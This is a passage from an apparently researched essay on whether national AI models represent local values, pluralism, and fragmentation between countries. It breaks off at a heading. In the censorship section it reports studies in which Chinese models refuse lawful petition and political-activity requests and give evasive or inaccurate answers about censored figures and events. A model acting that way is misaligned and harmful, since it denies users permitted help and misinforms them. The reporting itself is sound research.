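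Other recent results are more consistent with local models succeeding. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) tests what models know in many languages and finds that Gemini 3.5 Flash is the best model overall when the questions are in the local language, but not the best in 36 of the 91 languages. The best models in those languages may be other global ones, but a government that chose a model by its overall ranking could pick the wrong one for its language.

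*The Masked Advantage* (2026) examines roughly 80 models, including Greek, Polish, Persian and Arabic adaptations of global ones. Models generally answer better in English because they are more proficient in it. After controlling for this general proficiency, the study finds that almost all the models retrieve knowledge about a culture more easily in its own language. A national model that handles the local language better might therefore make better use of its knowledge of the culture. The Indian results are less encouraging, because asking in Hindi lowered accuracy on questions about both India and the United States.

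There is less evidence about the values of the newer models, though Yao and colleagues found that regional models represent a country worse than small samples of its people do. Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model might match Indian opinion better than Sarvam-M did, but the taboo test can't show this, because a model can warn a user about a taboo even if its other answers don't reflect the values behind it.

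### Do Chinese models have Chinese values?

China is the best place to look for an exception, because its companies train some of the world's strongest models from scratch. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues, 2026) concludes that American and Chinese models do reflect the values of their own countries.

Researchers collected 281 statements from Kialo, a debating website, and asked two American and two Chinese models whether they agreed with each one. Each statement counted towards one or more of Hofstede's six scores. For example, agreeing that unpaid internships should be banned counted as low acceptance of unequal power. The American models generally agreed with that statement, while the Chinese models tended to disagree.

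The study's main comparison uses only the statements on which the two groups of models gave different answers, and stretches the results to fit Hofstede's scale from 0 to 100. This makes the groups look further apart than they are. The table instead gives average scores over all relevant statements, on a scale from −2 to +2. The American models answered in English and the Chinese models in Chinese.

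| | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3 70B | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | −0.10 | −0.52 | −0.43 | −0.04 |
| Individualism | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Achievement and success | −0.33 | −0.58 | −0.55 | 0.00 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | −0.67 | 0.07 | −0.11 | −0.48 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.18 | 1.09 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Indulgence | −0.34 | 0.02 | 0.11 | −0.70 |

On all six scores, the two American models differ from each other by more than the American average differs from the Chinese average. DeepSeek is closer to Llama than to Qwen on every score except individualism. Negru and colleagues acknowledge that DeepSeek departs from Chinese values on several scores, while Qwen fits them well. Their conclusion about Chinese models therefore depends heavily on Qwen. Qwen was also the only model that clearly favoured China in Bladon and Bent's scenarios about international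 disputes.

Switching the prompts between English and Chinese had little effect on most scores. The exceptions included DeepSeek's power distance and GPT's uncertainty avoidance. The translations came from Google Translate and no Chinese speaker had checked them, so translation errors may have hidden some differences or created others.

Other researchers have also found that the developer's country has some influence on a model's values. Plum, Lutgen and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning*, describe a comparison by Karinshak and colleagues in which Chinese and American models each reflected some of the values of their home culture but were also similar in many ways.

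These findings seem to conflict with surveys that place Chinese models near the West. Luther and Brown found that both DeepSeek models they tested were closest to the United States. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* placed all four of its Chinese models, three versions of Qwen 2.5 and one of Yi, in the self-expressive half of the cultural map.

Both results can be true because Negru and colleagues mainly compared the models with one another, while the surveys compare each model with people. As an invented example, suppose that on some scale Americans average 80 and Chinese people 20, while an American model scores 75 and a Chinese model 65. The Chinese model is closer to Chinese people than the American model is, but it is still 45 points from them and only 15 from Americans.

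A developer's country can therefore influence a model's values without making them typical of that country. The influence also varies between companies. A ministry that chose a Chinese model to avoid American values might get values close to Llama's or quite different ones, depending on whether it chose DeepSeek or Qwen.

### Why national training changes so little

National models' small size probably explains much of the gap in knowledge, but it explains the gap in values less convincingly. Sarvam-M leans further towards the United States than Mistral 3.1, which is the same size, and many of the largest global models also give Western answers to value questions. There is little reason to expect that size alone would bring a national model's values closer to local ones.

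Inheritance from foreign base models probably matters more. Most of the Indian models started from a global one, and a base model's leanings can persist through a lot of further training. But inheritance can't be the only cause if Agarwal and colleagues are right that Krutrim-2, which also leans towards the United States, was pretrained from scratch in India. DeepSeek trains its own base models too.

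Agarwal and colleagues blame the training data. The developers of Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra machine-translated English example answers into Hindi or other Indian languages, and had little text by Indians. In one case, the original Hindi material included only about 6,000 how-to articles. An answer about marriage translated into Hindi still gives the same advice as the English original. This would explain why the models learned the language without moving towards Indian opinion.

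Later training may also contain little about any culture. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) cites an account in which explicit cultural content declines sharply across fine-tuning, alignment and reasoning training. If so, a developer could start with plenty of local text and still lose its influence by later training on the same maths problems and coding exercises as everyone else.

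The data explanation is plausible, but the Indian study doesn't prove it. Agarwal and colleagues compared finished models, which differ in their base models, languages and training methods as well as in how much of their data is translated. They did not train a second version of any model on original Indian text to see whether its answers changed.

A shortage of local feedback is another likely cause, but collecting more ratings may not solve the problem. Yao and colleagues examined an existing collection of conversations about values and controversial topics, in which people had chosen between models' replies and explained their choices. Only 11.4% of the explanations mentioned agreement with the reply's values, while 55.7% mentioned how helpful it was. Even when the two replies expressed very different values, people seldom gave that as their reason. If Indian raters choose in the same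 way, their ratings will mostly make a model more helpful and may leave its values largely unchanged.

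## Would many national models represent human variety better than one global model?

So far, most national models match local values no better than global models do. If every country had a model whose answers matched those of most people there, these models would probably represent people better than one global model on questions where national majorities disagree. But they would still leave out most of the variety in human values, which lies within countries. Some people who disagree with the majority in their own country would be worse off than with the global model.

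### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways in which a model can represent people who disagree:

- Overton pluralism means giving all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that a society finds acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if a sizeable part of the population agrees with it, or if the evidence supports it without settling the matter.
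- Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from a named point of view, such as a religion, a political philosophy or a country's culture.
- Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a particular population does. If 65% of Indians consider divorce unacceptable, the model would call it unacceptable in 65% of its replies.

National models are best suited to distributional pluralism, in which a model's answers match the spread of opinion in a population. Sorensen and colleagues ask whose opinions a general chatbot like ChatGPT should match. For a national model, the obvious answer is the country's population. However, they also present early evidence that standard post-training makes models worse at this matching. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) adds that survey opinions change over time and partly reflect existing inequalities, which a model would reproduce.

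Matching percentages is also more useful for simulating surveys than for giving advice. A woman who asks once whether to leave her husband gets only one reply, so it doesn't help her that other users get different ones.

For advice, Overton pluralism seems more useful, but a set of national models doesn't provide it, because someone who uses only the Indian model sees only that model's answer. A single model can offer several views, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a small model to do so. It contrasts this with an earlier system, Modular Pluralism, in which a base model draws on several models trained for particular communities and another model summarises their answers. National models could serve as the community models in such a system. With either approach, someone has to decide which views are reasonable, and a poor choice gives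 fringe opinions the same weight as common ones.

Choosing a national model is a crude form of steering, with country as the only setting. It could also make further steering harder. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a model too fixed on one perspective is of little use to people who don't share it. They were writing about the liberal, wealthy American lean of many models, but an Indian feminist might have the same problem with a model trained to give the typical Indian answer. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that steering has to represent the requested view faithfully, and a change in the answer doesn't prove that it has.

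### The pressure of a single default

The main argument for many models is that a shared default can change how people live and write. If a billion people use the same assistant, even a slight bias in its suggestions reaches all of them. *Epistemic Subordination* (2026) argues that generative AI compresses human culture into one model whose defaults follow the "median culture". It also argues that laws protecting a variety of viewpoints in the media are little help, because they assume that varied knowledge already exists and only needs a way to reach the public. The defaults are closer to opinion in rich Western countries than to the middle of world opinion, so "median" overstates how representative they are.

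The best evidence of such pressure comes from an experiment by Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. They asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English: one each about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and one asking their boss for two weeks' leave. About half the participants saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed, which they could accept with one key. The prompt given to GPT-4o did not mention any country.

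The researchers measured how similar the Indian and American texts were by comparing numerical representations of their meaning. They also trained a simple program to predict whether a text's writer was Indian or American.

| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of Indian and American texts | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct guesses, all texts | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| Correct guesses, emails to the boss | 82.9% | 60.0% |

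The drop for the emails is the most interesting result, because a request for leave doesn't normally mention Diwali or a Bollywood actor. With suggestions, the program did little better than always guessing "Indian", which would have been right 55% of the time. The suggestions therefore seem to have changed the style of the writing as well as its subjects. Correcting Indians' grammar doesn't explain this, since the suggestions reduced errors by a similar amount in both groups.

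Indians who used the suggestions wrote more like unassisted Americans (an effect of 0.22 standard deviations), while Americans who used them wrote only slightly more like unassisted Indians (0.12). One Indian writing without help described making biryani in the Malabar style with nutmeg and eating it with raita, lemon pickle and date chutney, while another who had help praised biryani's "rich flavors and spices".

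There is less evidence that the suggestions changed what people chose to write about. The first food suggested was always pizza or sushi and the first festival was always Christmas, but participants mostly ignored these. Sushi appeared in three Indian essays written with suggestions and in none written without. The share of Indians who chose Christmas was 13.9% with suggestions and 12.5% without, a difference too small to be meaningful in groups of 36 and 24 people. The similarity scores come from thousands of pairs of texts by only 118 writers, so they are less certain than scores from that many independent comparisons would be. The experiment also did not test whether changes in people's writing lasted after the suggestions stopped.

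This evidence counts against a single unadapted default more strongly than it supports national models, because the Indian model Sarvam-M did little better than GPT-4o in the later writing experiment. A default matters most in tools like this one, which offer suggestions without letting the writer specify a culture.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues more broadly that cultural diversity protects societies from cascading failures, as biodiversity protects ecosystems. The comparison applies to national models only if they differ from one another. Dozens of national models adapted from Llama, Qwen or Mistral and trained on example answers from the same few chatbots could share most of their faults.

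### A patchwork of local norms

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) make a more developed argument in *Societal and technological progress*. Several of them work at Google DeepMind, though they write in a personal capacity. They argue that some disagreements persist despite education, information and time to think, so it is better to ask how people who disagree can live together. They reject the assumption that rational people with enough time and information would eventually agree on one set of values. If that assumption were true, developers could try to discover those values and build them into every model.

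They borrow the philosopher Richard Rorty's image of moral progress as sewing a large patchwork quilt. Courts, parliaments, property rules and habits of compromise hold together communities with different norms. Legislators who want very different things can still pass laws because they accept the legislature's procedures. In the same way, people could live with one another's AI models without sharing the models' values.

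For AI, Leibo and colleagues recommend four things:

- models that know more about the situation they are used in
- communities that can adapt the models they use
- continual updating as norms change
- control divided among users, app developers, platforms and regulators

They also argue that a single model has to be bland. A joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant would be out of place in technical support, so a model without information about its setting will behave as if it were in the least forgiving one. A more capable model would have the same problem, because it would still lack information about its users.

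Critics might call this relativism, since it seems to let each community decide what is right. Leibo and colleagues reply that people can study and improve the procedures for managing conflict even if norms differ, and that societies can still condemn extreme acts such as war crimes. The developer of a shared base model would keep basic safety limits, and others would adapt the model within those limits.

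That reply doesn't settle who sets the limits or how much they cover. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that no model should adapt to values below a moral floor, however common they are. For example, a model that matched Egyptian opinion exactly would have to become more accepting of beating children. Few developers would want that, so even supporters of local values probably don't want a perfect match.

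The patchwork argument also supports more variety than national models would offer. The communities that Leibo and colleagues describe include trade unions, religious groups and indigenous peoples. One official model for a whole country could impose a single set of norms on all of them, as a global model does. It would also give control to one government, whereas Leibo and colleagues recommend dividing control.

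### How much disagreement lies between countries?

Whether national models help depends on how much of the variety in values lies between countries. In a hypothetical example with two countries of equal size, 60% of people in country A and 40% in country B answer yes to the same yes-or-no question.

Half of the people across both countries say yes, so the total variance, a standard measure of spread, is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each country's share of yes answers differs from the overall share by 0.1, so the variance between the countries is 0.1² = 0.01. Differences between the countries therefore account for 0.01 / 0.25 = 4% of the total variance. The other 96% is variation among people in the same country.

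Now suppose that a model always gives one answer. If a single global model says yes, it matches 60% of people in A and 40% in B, or 50% overall. Two national models that each follow their own majority match 60% of people in both countries. Here are the results for other levels of disagreement:

| Yes in A | Yes in B | Variation between countries | People matched by one model | People matched by two national models |
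|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 4% | 50% | 60% |
| 72% | 28% | 19% | 50% | 72% |
| 90% | 10% | 64% | 50% | 90% |
| 90% | 60% | 12% | 75% | 75% |

Even when only 4% of the variation lies between countries, national models match an extra tenth of the people. The percentage understates how much countries matter here, because it is calculated from the squared difference between them. But in the last row, national models match no more people than a global model does, because the majority says yes in both countries. On divorce, for example, models that followed the national majority would call it unacceptable in India, but not in Sweden, the United States or Kenya.

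National models would also leave some people worse off, which the averages don't show. If country B replaces a global model that says yes with a national one that says no, 60% of its people gain an answer they agree with and 40% lose one. A national model that tried to represent both groups by saying no 60% of the time would match a randomly chosen person's answer only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). It would represent the country more fairly but give up most of the gain in matching individuals.

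Real values seem closer to the top of the table than the third row. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, combined 558 studies that used Hofstede's framework and found that about 80% of the variation in cultural values lies within countries. Hofstede acknowledged that country explained only 4.2% of the variation in answers to his questions. That figure is probably too low for people's underlying values, because single answers contain a lot of noise, such as misreadings and passing moods, which counts as variation within countries.

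Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, reached a similar conclusion from three large datasets, the largest covering 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more agreement than disagreement about which values matter most. People nearly everywhere gave high importance to values connected with autonomy, relationships and competence. Only conformity seemed to be shared within countries and to differ between them. Where people everywhere agree, one global model could represent them as well as many national models could.

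People's values still differ more by country than by education, income, age or gender. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) used World Values Survey data to compare groups that differed in one characteristic, and measured how far apart their answers were on a scale where 0 means identical. Groups from different countries differed by 0.478 on average, while groups that differed in education, income, age or gender differed by 0.214 to 0.288. This is compatible with the result of Taras and colleagues, because people of the same age, education, income and gender in the same country can still disagree.

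A good reply to the whole calculation draws on Schwartz (2014), who argues in *Rethinking the Concept and Measurement of Societal Culture* that a society's culture can be the set of values that underlies and justifies how its institutions work, whether or not its members share those values. Someone in Japan has to deal with Japanese schools, employers and courts even if they disagree with the values behind them. On this view, a national model can be useful to dissenters too, if it can accurately describe what others will expect of them.

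But the model would then need to distinguish what people value from what they think is expected. Yao and colleagues asked their participants about both, but most surveys give developers data only on what people value.

Greenfield (2013) expects differences within countries to grow and differences between countries to shrink as cities, formal education and the internet spread almost everywhere. Recent opinion on divorce doesn't fit this prediction well. The shares of Kenyans and Indians who called divorce unacceptable were only about six percentage points apart in 2013, but 35 points apart by 2025. One question can't refute a general trend, but it shows that countries don't always converge.

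### Class, religion and country in Europe

Most comparisons of models with people use national averages, so they cannot show which people within a country a model represents. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral AI and DeepSeek with 50,116 individual respondents to the European Social Survey in 29 European countries and Israel. The researchers asked each model 47 questions in English on topics such as trust, gay rights and climate change. They asked each question 20 times and used the model's most common answer.

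Each pair of person and model received a score of 1 minus the average distance between their answers, measured as a share of the scale's length. The models' average scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.75. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest; it often chose the middle of the scale, so its answers were never very far from anyone's. The table shows some of the gaps between groups, averaged over the ten models.

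| Groups, with the better matched first | Gap in score |
|---|---|
| Swedes and Bulgarians | 0.090 |
| Protestants, and Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians | 0.051 |
| People most and least comfortable with their household income | 0.039 |
| Women and men | 0.010 |

People who were better off, better educated or less religious were closer to the models. Muslims were further from the models than any other social group in the study. People who did not feel part of their country's ethnic majority also scored below average.

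When Wightman and colleagues reweighted the respondents so that every country had a similar mix of age, education, income and other characteristics, the gaps between countries hardly changed. This helps answer whether models have Western values or just those of educated, prosperous people. Within Europe, education and wealth matter, but they don't explain why the models are closer to Swedes than to Bulgarians.

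A Bulgarian model could therefore close a real gap. But country alone explained only 7% to 28% of the differences between individuals' scores, depending on the model. The 15 social characteristics together explained about as much or less. Country and these characteristics combined still left 57% to 72% of the differences unexplained. These figures are about how well people match a model, so they can't be compared directly with the 80% from Taras and colleagues, but both suggest that people within a country differ widely.

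Country explained much less of the variation on 21 questions about abstract values, such as the importance of tradition or security, for the OpenAI and DeepSeek models and Mistral's medium-sized one. National models may therefore be more useful for questions about public issues than for questions about what people want from life. The social divides in the study also looked similar across Europe, so a Bulgarian model could represent the average Bulgarian better without narrowing the gap in how well it represents richer and poorer Bulgarians.

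### One stereotype per country

Models may treat a country as a single typical person. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, tested this with the same European survey and two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Wang described 685 respondents from each of 30 countries to the models, asked for each person's answers to 42 questions, and compared the models' answers with the actual ones.

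When the description gave only age and gender, the models' answers did not reflect how countries differ. For Qwen, the typical correlation between the simulated and real national averages was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52. Adding up to 16 further facts, including education, income and political views, did not consistently improve the results, and some made them worse.

The models could barely tell people in the same country apart. In the main tests, the typical correlation between a model's answers and those of the people it was imitating never exceeded 0.03, while a simple statistical formula using five facts about each person reached 0.21. In a repeated run, 95% of the variation in the model's answers within a country was random. The country's name seems to trigger one expectation, and more information about the person doesn't correct it.

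Country is the most informative single fact, so relying on it could be sensible, but Wang points out that extra facts should then at least not reduce accuracy. Simply averaging the survey results of neighbouring countries also estimated national opinion better than Qwen did, with a typical error of 0.056 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.180 for Qwen. Larger models might do better on these tasks, and part of the problem came from the answer format. Labelling the ends of the scale in words instead of giving only numbers raised the correlation for individuals, but only to 0.08.

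Standard tests can miss this kind of stereotyping. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) notes that most of them check whether a model's average matches a group's average, which a model could achieve by giving every member of the group the same typical answer. A national model could pass the same way. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) finds signs of a related problem in the models' answers on religion and corruption, which followed the direction of human opinion but seemed to exaggerate how much people agree.

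### Who gets to speak for a culture?

National borders often don't follow cultural ones. Taras and colleagues give the example of Nigeria, which the British created in 1914 by joining two colonies for administrative convenience. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (2025) objects that many cultural tests for AI treat nations as natural units and so hide ethnic, religious and linguistic differences. One such test gives Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand a single label.

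National models would have the most difficulty representing people without a state of their own. Kurds live mainly in Turkey, Iraq, Iran and Syria, so four national models could each treat them as a minority, and none might work well in Kurdish. Migrants and their children would instead have two or more national models that each fit part of their lives. A government can still choose to include a small group, as the Apertus team did with Romansh, but that depends on the group's standing with it.

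Even a fair vote on a model's values doesn't protect minorities. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes large models as "majoritarian machines" and argues that asking the public to help write a model's principles may reproduce the majority's bias. Democracies use constitutional rights to limit what a majority can do, and the paper recommends giving models similar principles for weighing conflicting values. In Sri Lanka, the survey behind *LKValues* excluded minority values by keeping only those that more than half of its respondents endorsed. A developer could instead keep the less popular values and record which groups hold them.

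In *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, Mushkani (2026) asks who chooses the categories. A questionnaire may record that nearly everyone considers family very important without establishing whether they count cousins, ancestors or a same-sex partner as family. Collecting more people's answers won't fix this if they had no say in the question. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) questions who benefits from sovereign AI, which the chip company NVIDIA promotes as a way for countries to "codify" their culture. It argues that such language can disguise a business that depends on data workers from the communities it promises to serve.

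In *A Canadian Cloud Is Not Enough*, Lee (2026) supports Canadian control of AI but opposes giving models one set of "Canadian values", because values differ between provinces, generations, Indigenous nations and immigrant communities. Instead, Lee proposes that Indigenous peoples decide how others use and represent their knowledge, that public bodies buy only systems tested with the groups who will use them, and that people be able to appeal to a human when a model affects a decision about them. Lee also wants testing to continue after release, because cultures change and a model that fits a country now may misrepresent it in ten years.

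### One steerable model, or one model per person

A single steerable model could serve people whom national models miss. A Kurd in Istanbul, a Hindu in London and an atheist in Cairo could each ask for the point of view they want. The strongest global models also already answer questions about many countries' customs more accurately than those countries' own models do. But people rarely say where they live or what they believe, so most would still get the model's default point of view.

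Developers could reduce this problem by having the model ask users for context. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* gives the example of a user who wants to know whether a contract is enforceable. The answer depends on the country, so a model that assumes American law without saying so is not neutral. It could infer the country from the user's location, language or earlier messages, but asking would be better. This works well for law and customs. Values are harder, because knowing only a user's country reveals little about what they think, and evidence from Wang suggests that adding age, education and income may not help.

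Personal adaptation avoids that problem by using what each person has said. Wang cites work by Park and colleagues, who gave language models people's interviews or survey answers. The models predicted those people's answers 82% to 86% as accurately as the people repeated their own answers two weeks later. Their accuracy also varied less between racial and political groups than that of models given only demographic facts. In the invented example with 60% and 40%, national models would match 60% of people, while a model given every user's opinion would match everyone.

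The drawback is that the model needs a lot of private information, and Leibo and colleagues accept that this would require strong limits on who can see it. New users would still get default responses until the model had some information about them. Good advice also depends on more than the user's own values. Someone deciding how to tell their parents about a divorce needs advice that takes the parents into account as well.

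The best argument for national models is that, even with these alternatives, somebody still has to choose the default. A public body may be a better choice for this than a foreign company because citizens can question the public body's decisions. It also has more reason to collect text in a small language and to keep up with local law. This argument is much stronger in some countries than in others, since it depends on citizens being able to object in practice.

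The options can be combined, for instance by giving a country its own default and letting users steer away from it or teach the model their own views. A government that wanted pluralism would then have to test how well the model matches the national average, how well it serves people outside the majority, and whether those people can get a different answer by asking for one.

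## Would many national models divide people from one another?

If national models came to match local opinion, people in different countries would get different answers to some of the same questions. In the Policy Center for the New South's *Internationally Fragmented Data Could Lead to Geopolitically Antagonistic AI* (2026), a Moroccan think tank warns that differing data laws in Europe, China and the United States could produce contradictory bodies of training data. Models trained on them might contradict one another too, and so add to the mistrust between countries. This fear of fragmentation combines several claims that need different evidence:

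- models from different countries will disagree about facts and history as well as values
- governments will present censorship as cultural fit
- people and AI agents that rely on different models will cooperate less well
- countries will find it harder to agree on common safety rules

There is good evidence that models from different countries treat some political subjects differently, and that Chinese models avoid subjects China's government censors. The evidence on cooperation is limited. An opposite worry is that national models built from the same few foreign models will be too alike.

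### Disagreement about politicians and events

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) made the broadest comparison of models from different blocs. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, in as many of the six official languages of the United Nations as each model supported. Each model then read its own description in a new conversation and rated how positively the writer seemed to view the person. The first request did not mention opinions, so it was closer to an ordinary question than a survey question is.

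Chinese models asked in Chinese were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders than American models asked in English were. The American models were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human-rights activists. Models from Arab countries differed most from the rest and were relatively negative about figures associated with equality, minority groups and human rights.

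These are mostly differences in judgement and emphasis. The researchers checked the descriptions against Wikipedia and filtered out poor ones, so the remaining descriptions broadly agreed on who each person was. Some of the gap could also come from the ratings, since each model rated its own text.

Buyl and colleagues also found large differences between models from the same country. Google's Gemini was more favourable to figures with progressive values, while xAI's Grok was more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty. Among Chinese models, Baidu's was more supportive of China and Russia, and Alibaba's was more supportive of the United States and Europe. An American who switches from Gemini to Grok therefore gets a different view of politics without using a foreign model.

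The study has since appeared in the journal *npj Artificial Intelligence*. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, said in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) that the effects may be small individually but could matter given how many people will use these models. The models studied date from 2024 or earlier.

Disagreement about facts is more serious. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. Many of the questions were about events or people that the Chinese government had censored online. The table shows refusal rates for questions in Chinese.

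| Model | Refused to answer | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (2023) | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek (2025) | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot (2023) | 32% | between 8% and 22% |
| ChatGLM (2023) | 10% | 8% |
| Five American models | 0% to 3% | 6% to 10% |

An answer counted as completely inaccurate if it missed the key facts, so the last column includes answers that avoided the question as well as those that made things up. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. Another answered a question about internet censorship without mentioning the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. But two of the four Chinese models were at least as accurate as some of the American ones, and the main difference was how often they refused to answer.

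The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions. The models therefore seem to give mostly the same facts and to differ on the subjects a government restricts. That could still do a lot of harm, because someone who has never heard of Liu Xiaobo has no reason to check whether a model has left him out.

Using a foreign model only partly solves this. Osmonbekov (2026), in *AI models can’t hallucinate away Chinese censorship*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers closer to Beijing's position when questioned in Chinese rather than English. All the models Pan and Xu tested in both languages also refused more often in Chinese, although the language mattered less than where the model came from.

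### Cultural fit or censorship?

Governments of all kinds say they want AI to reflect national values. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, points out that for non-democracies this includes controlling the output of foreign models, and that a government can repurpose its own AI for repression and surveillance. Chinese law requires providers to uphold official values, and 611 generative AI services had completed compulsory registration by November 2025, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

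A model that respects local sensitivities can look much like one that enforces a government's wishes. An experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, helps to distinguish them. They wrote requests as if from ordinary citizens seeking help with lawful, non-violent political activity, such as drafting a statement or organising a petition. They made three versions of each request, changing only the names of the cities and the government. The table shows how often models refused the English versions.

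| Models | Request about China | Request about a foreign democracy | Request about an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6) | 86% | 24% | 29% |
| Four American (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 23% | 0% | under 1% |

Kimi, for example, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city, but refused to do so for Chinese cities and directed the user to official channels.

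The Chinese models also refused 54% of requests to mobilise people in support of the government, compared with 24% of requests merely to express support for it. Adapting to local norms could explain why a model refuses to help with a petition, which may be ordinary in Canada and offensive in China, but a cultural taboo against supporting the government is hard to imagine. The pattern fits earlier research, which found that Chinese censors worry more about people organising than about criticism as such. The models were less selective than those censors, however, because they also refused 42% of requests to criticise the government that involved no organising.

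The experiment does not show why the models behave this way. American models also refused more requests about China, perhaps because their developers worry about the user's safety, so a refusal does not prove that a state demanded it. Pan and Xu likewise caution that their comparison does not prove that regulation caused the refusals. However, ChatGLM, the only Chinese model they tested from before the 2023 rules, refused the least of the four.

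When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the models gave evasive or heavily qualified answers 23% of the time, compared with 2% in English. A foreign regulator who tested them only in English, or counted only outright refusals, would underestimate how often they avoid answering in Chinese.

There is less evidence about other countries. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused to answer very often when asked in Russian about political figures. It cautions that some of the responses it counted as refusals only said that the model had no information about the person. The reported plan for an Emirati ChatGPT that favours the monarchy's position would be a clearer case if OpenAI carried it out.

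The cultural argument for national models makes censorship easier to defend. A ministry that says its model reflects "our values" can describe any criticism of the model as foreign interference, including criticism from its own citizens. However, most national models have nothing to do with censorship, and governments can censor without a cultural argument.

### Cooperation between people and between agents

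No experiment yet seems to have had people advised by different national models try to work together. The nearest evidence on people comes from a study of persuasion, *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), in which participants were told which country their model came from. Before the conversation, they felt less human-like trust towards a model labelled Chinese, but the label did not make them significantly harder to persuade. People may therefore be more open to foreign models than those who fear fragmentation assume, which could be reassuring or worrying depending on what the models say.

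Most of the other evidence concerns AI agents, models that act on a user's behalf, such as by negotiating a price. *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) studied four Chinese models using the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players who cooperate get 3 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0.

Each model wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the game. Zúñiga Bolívar then simulated small populations in which the more successful strategies spread. Aggressive strategies took over in 1% of runs when Qwen3-Max wrote the strategies and in 9% when DeepSeek V4 Pro did. The Chinese models averaged 5%, as did the Western models in earlier work, so the results varied more by company than by whether the model was Chinese or Western. But each model's strategies played only against others by the same model,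 so the result does not show how a Chinese agent and an American one would treat each other.

Language affects bargaining too, though not in a consistent direction. Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Language of Bargaining*, ran 4,320 games between older OpenAI and Anthropic models. In one game, a model proposes how to divide a sum, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. The second model accepted 93% of proposals in English, 84% in Gujarati and 87% in Punjabi. In another game, where both models could gain by exchanging resources, they traded about 16% more in Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati than in English. Both models in a game always used the same language, so these games did not test communication across cultures either.

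Such results are also poor evidence of national character. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that models' willingness to cooperate varied with the prompt language, but it does not treat the variation as cultural because its Arabic and Chinese prompts described the goal differently from the others.

Two experiments did mix different models, or at least different labels. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 models questions with one right answer and showed them seven other participants who all agreed on a wrong one. The models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when the participants had no labels, and 6.9% of the time when the participants were labelled as members of another model family. The meaningless labels "Group Blue" and "Group Green" had an even larger effect.

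Ignoring the others made sense here because they were wrong, but the models also handled correct answers from outsiders badly. When their own group agreed on a wrong answer, the models followed it 16.7% of the time, and adding one outsider who gave the right answer raised this to 21.4%. If agents from different countries reacted this way to national labels, they could fail to correct one another's mistakes. This looks fairly easy to fix, since most of these effects disappeared when the models reasoned step by step before answering.

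*OpenSocialJax* (2026) had five different models play together in simulated worlds with shared resources. In one, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning a river that the whole team depended on, while the models that cleaned least gained the most. The mixed team collected more apples than every single-model team except the all-Claude team. In another world, the mixed team used up a shared orchard far sooner than the all-Claude team did. Agents can therefore undermine or exploit one another because they have different habits of cooperation, though nothing in the experiment suggests that those habits are national.

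### Common safety rules

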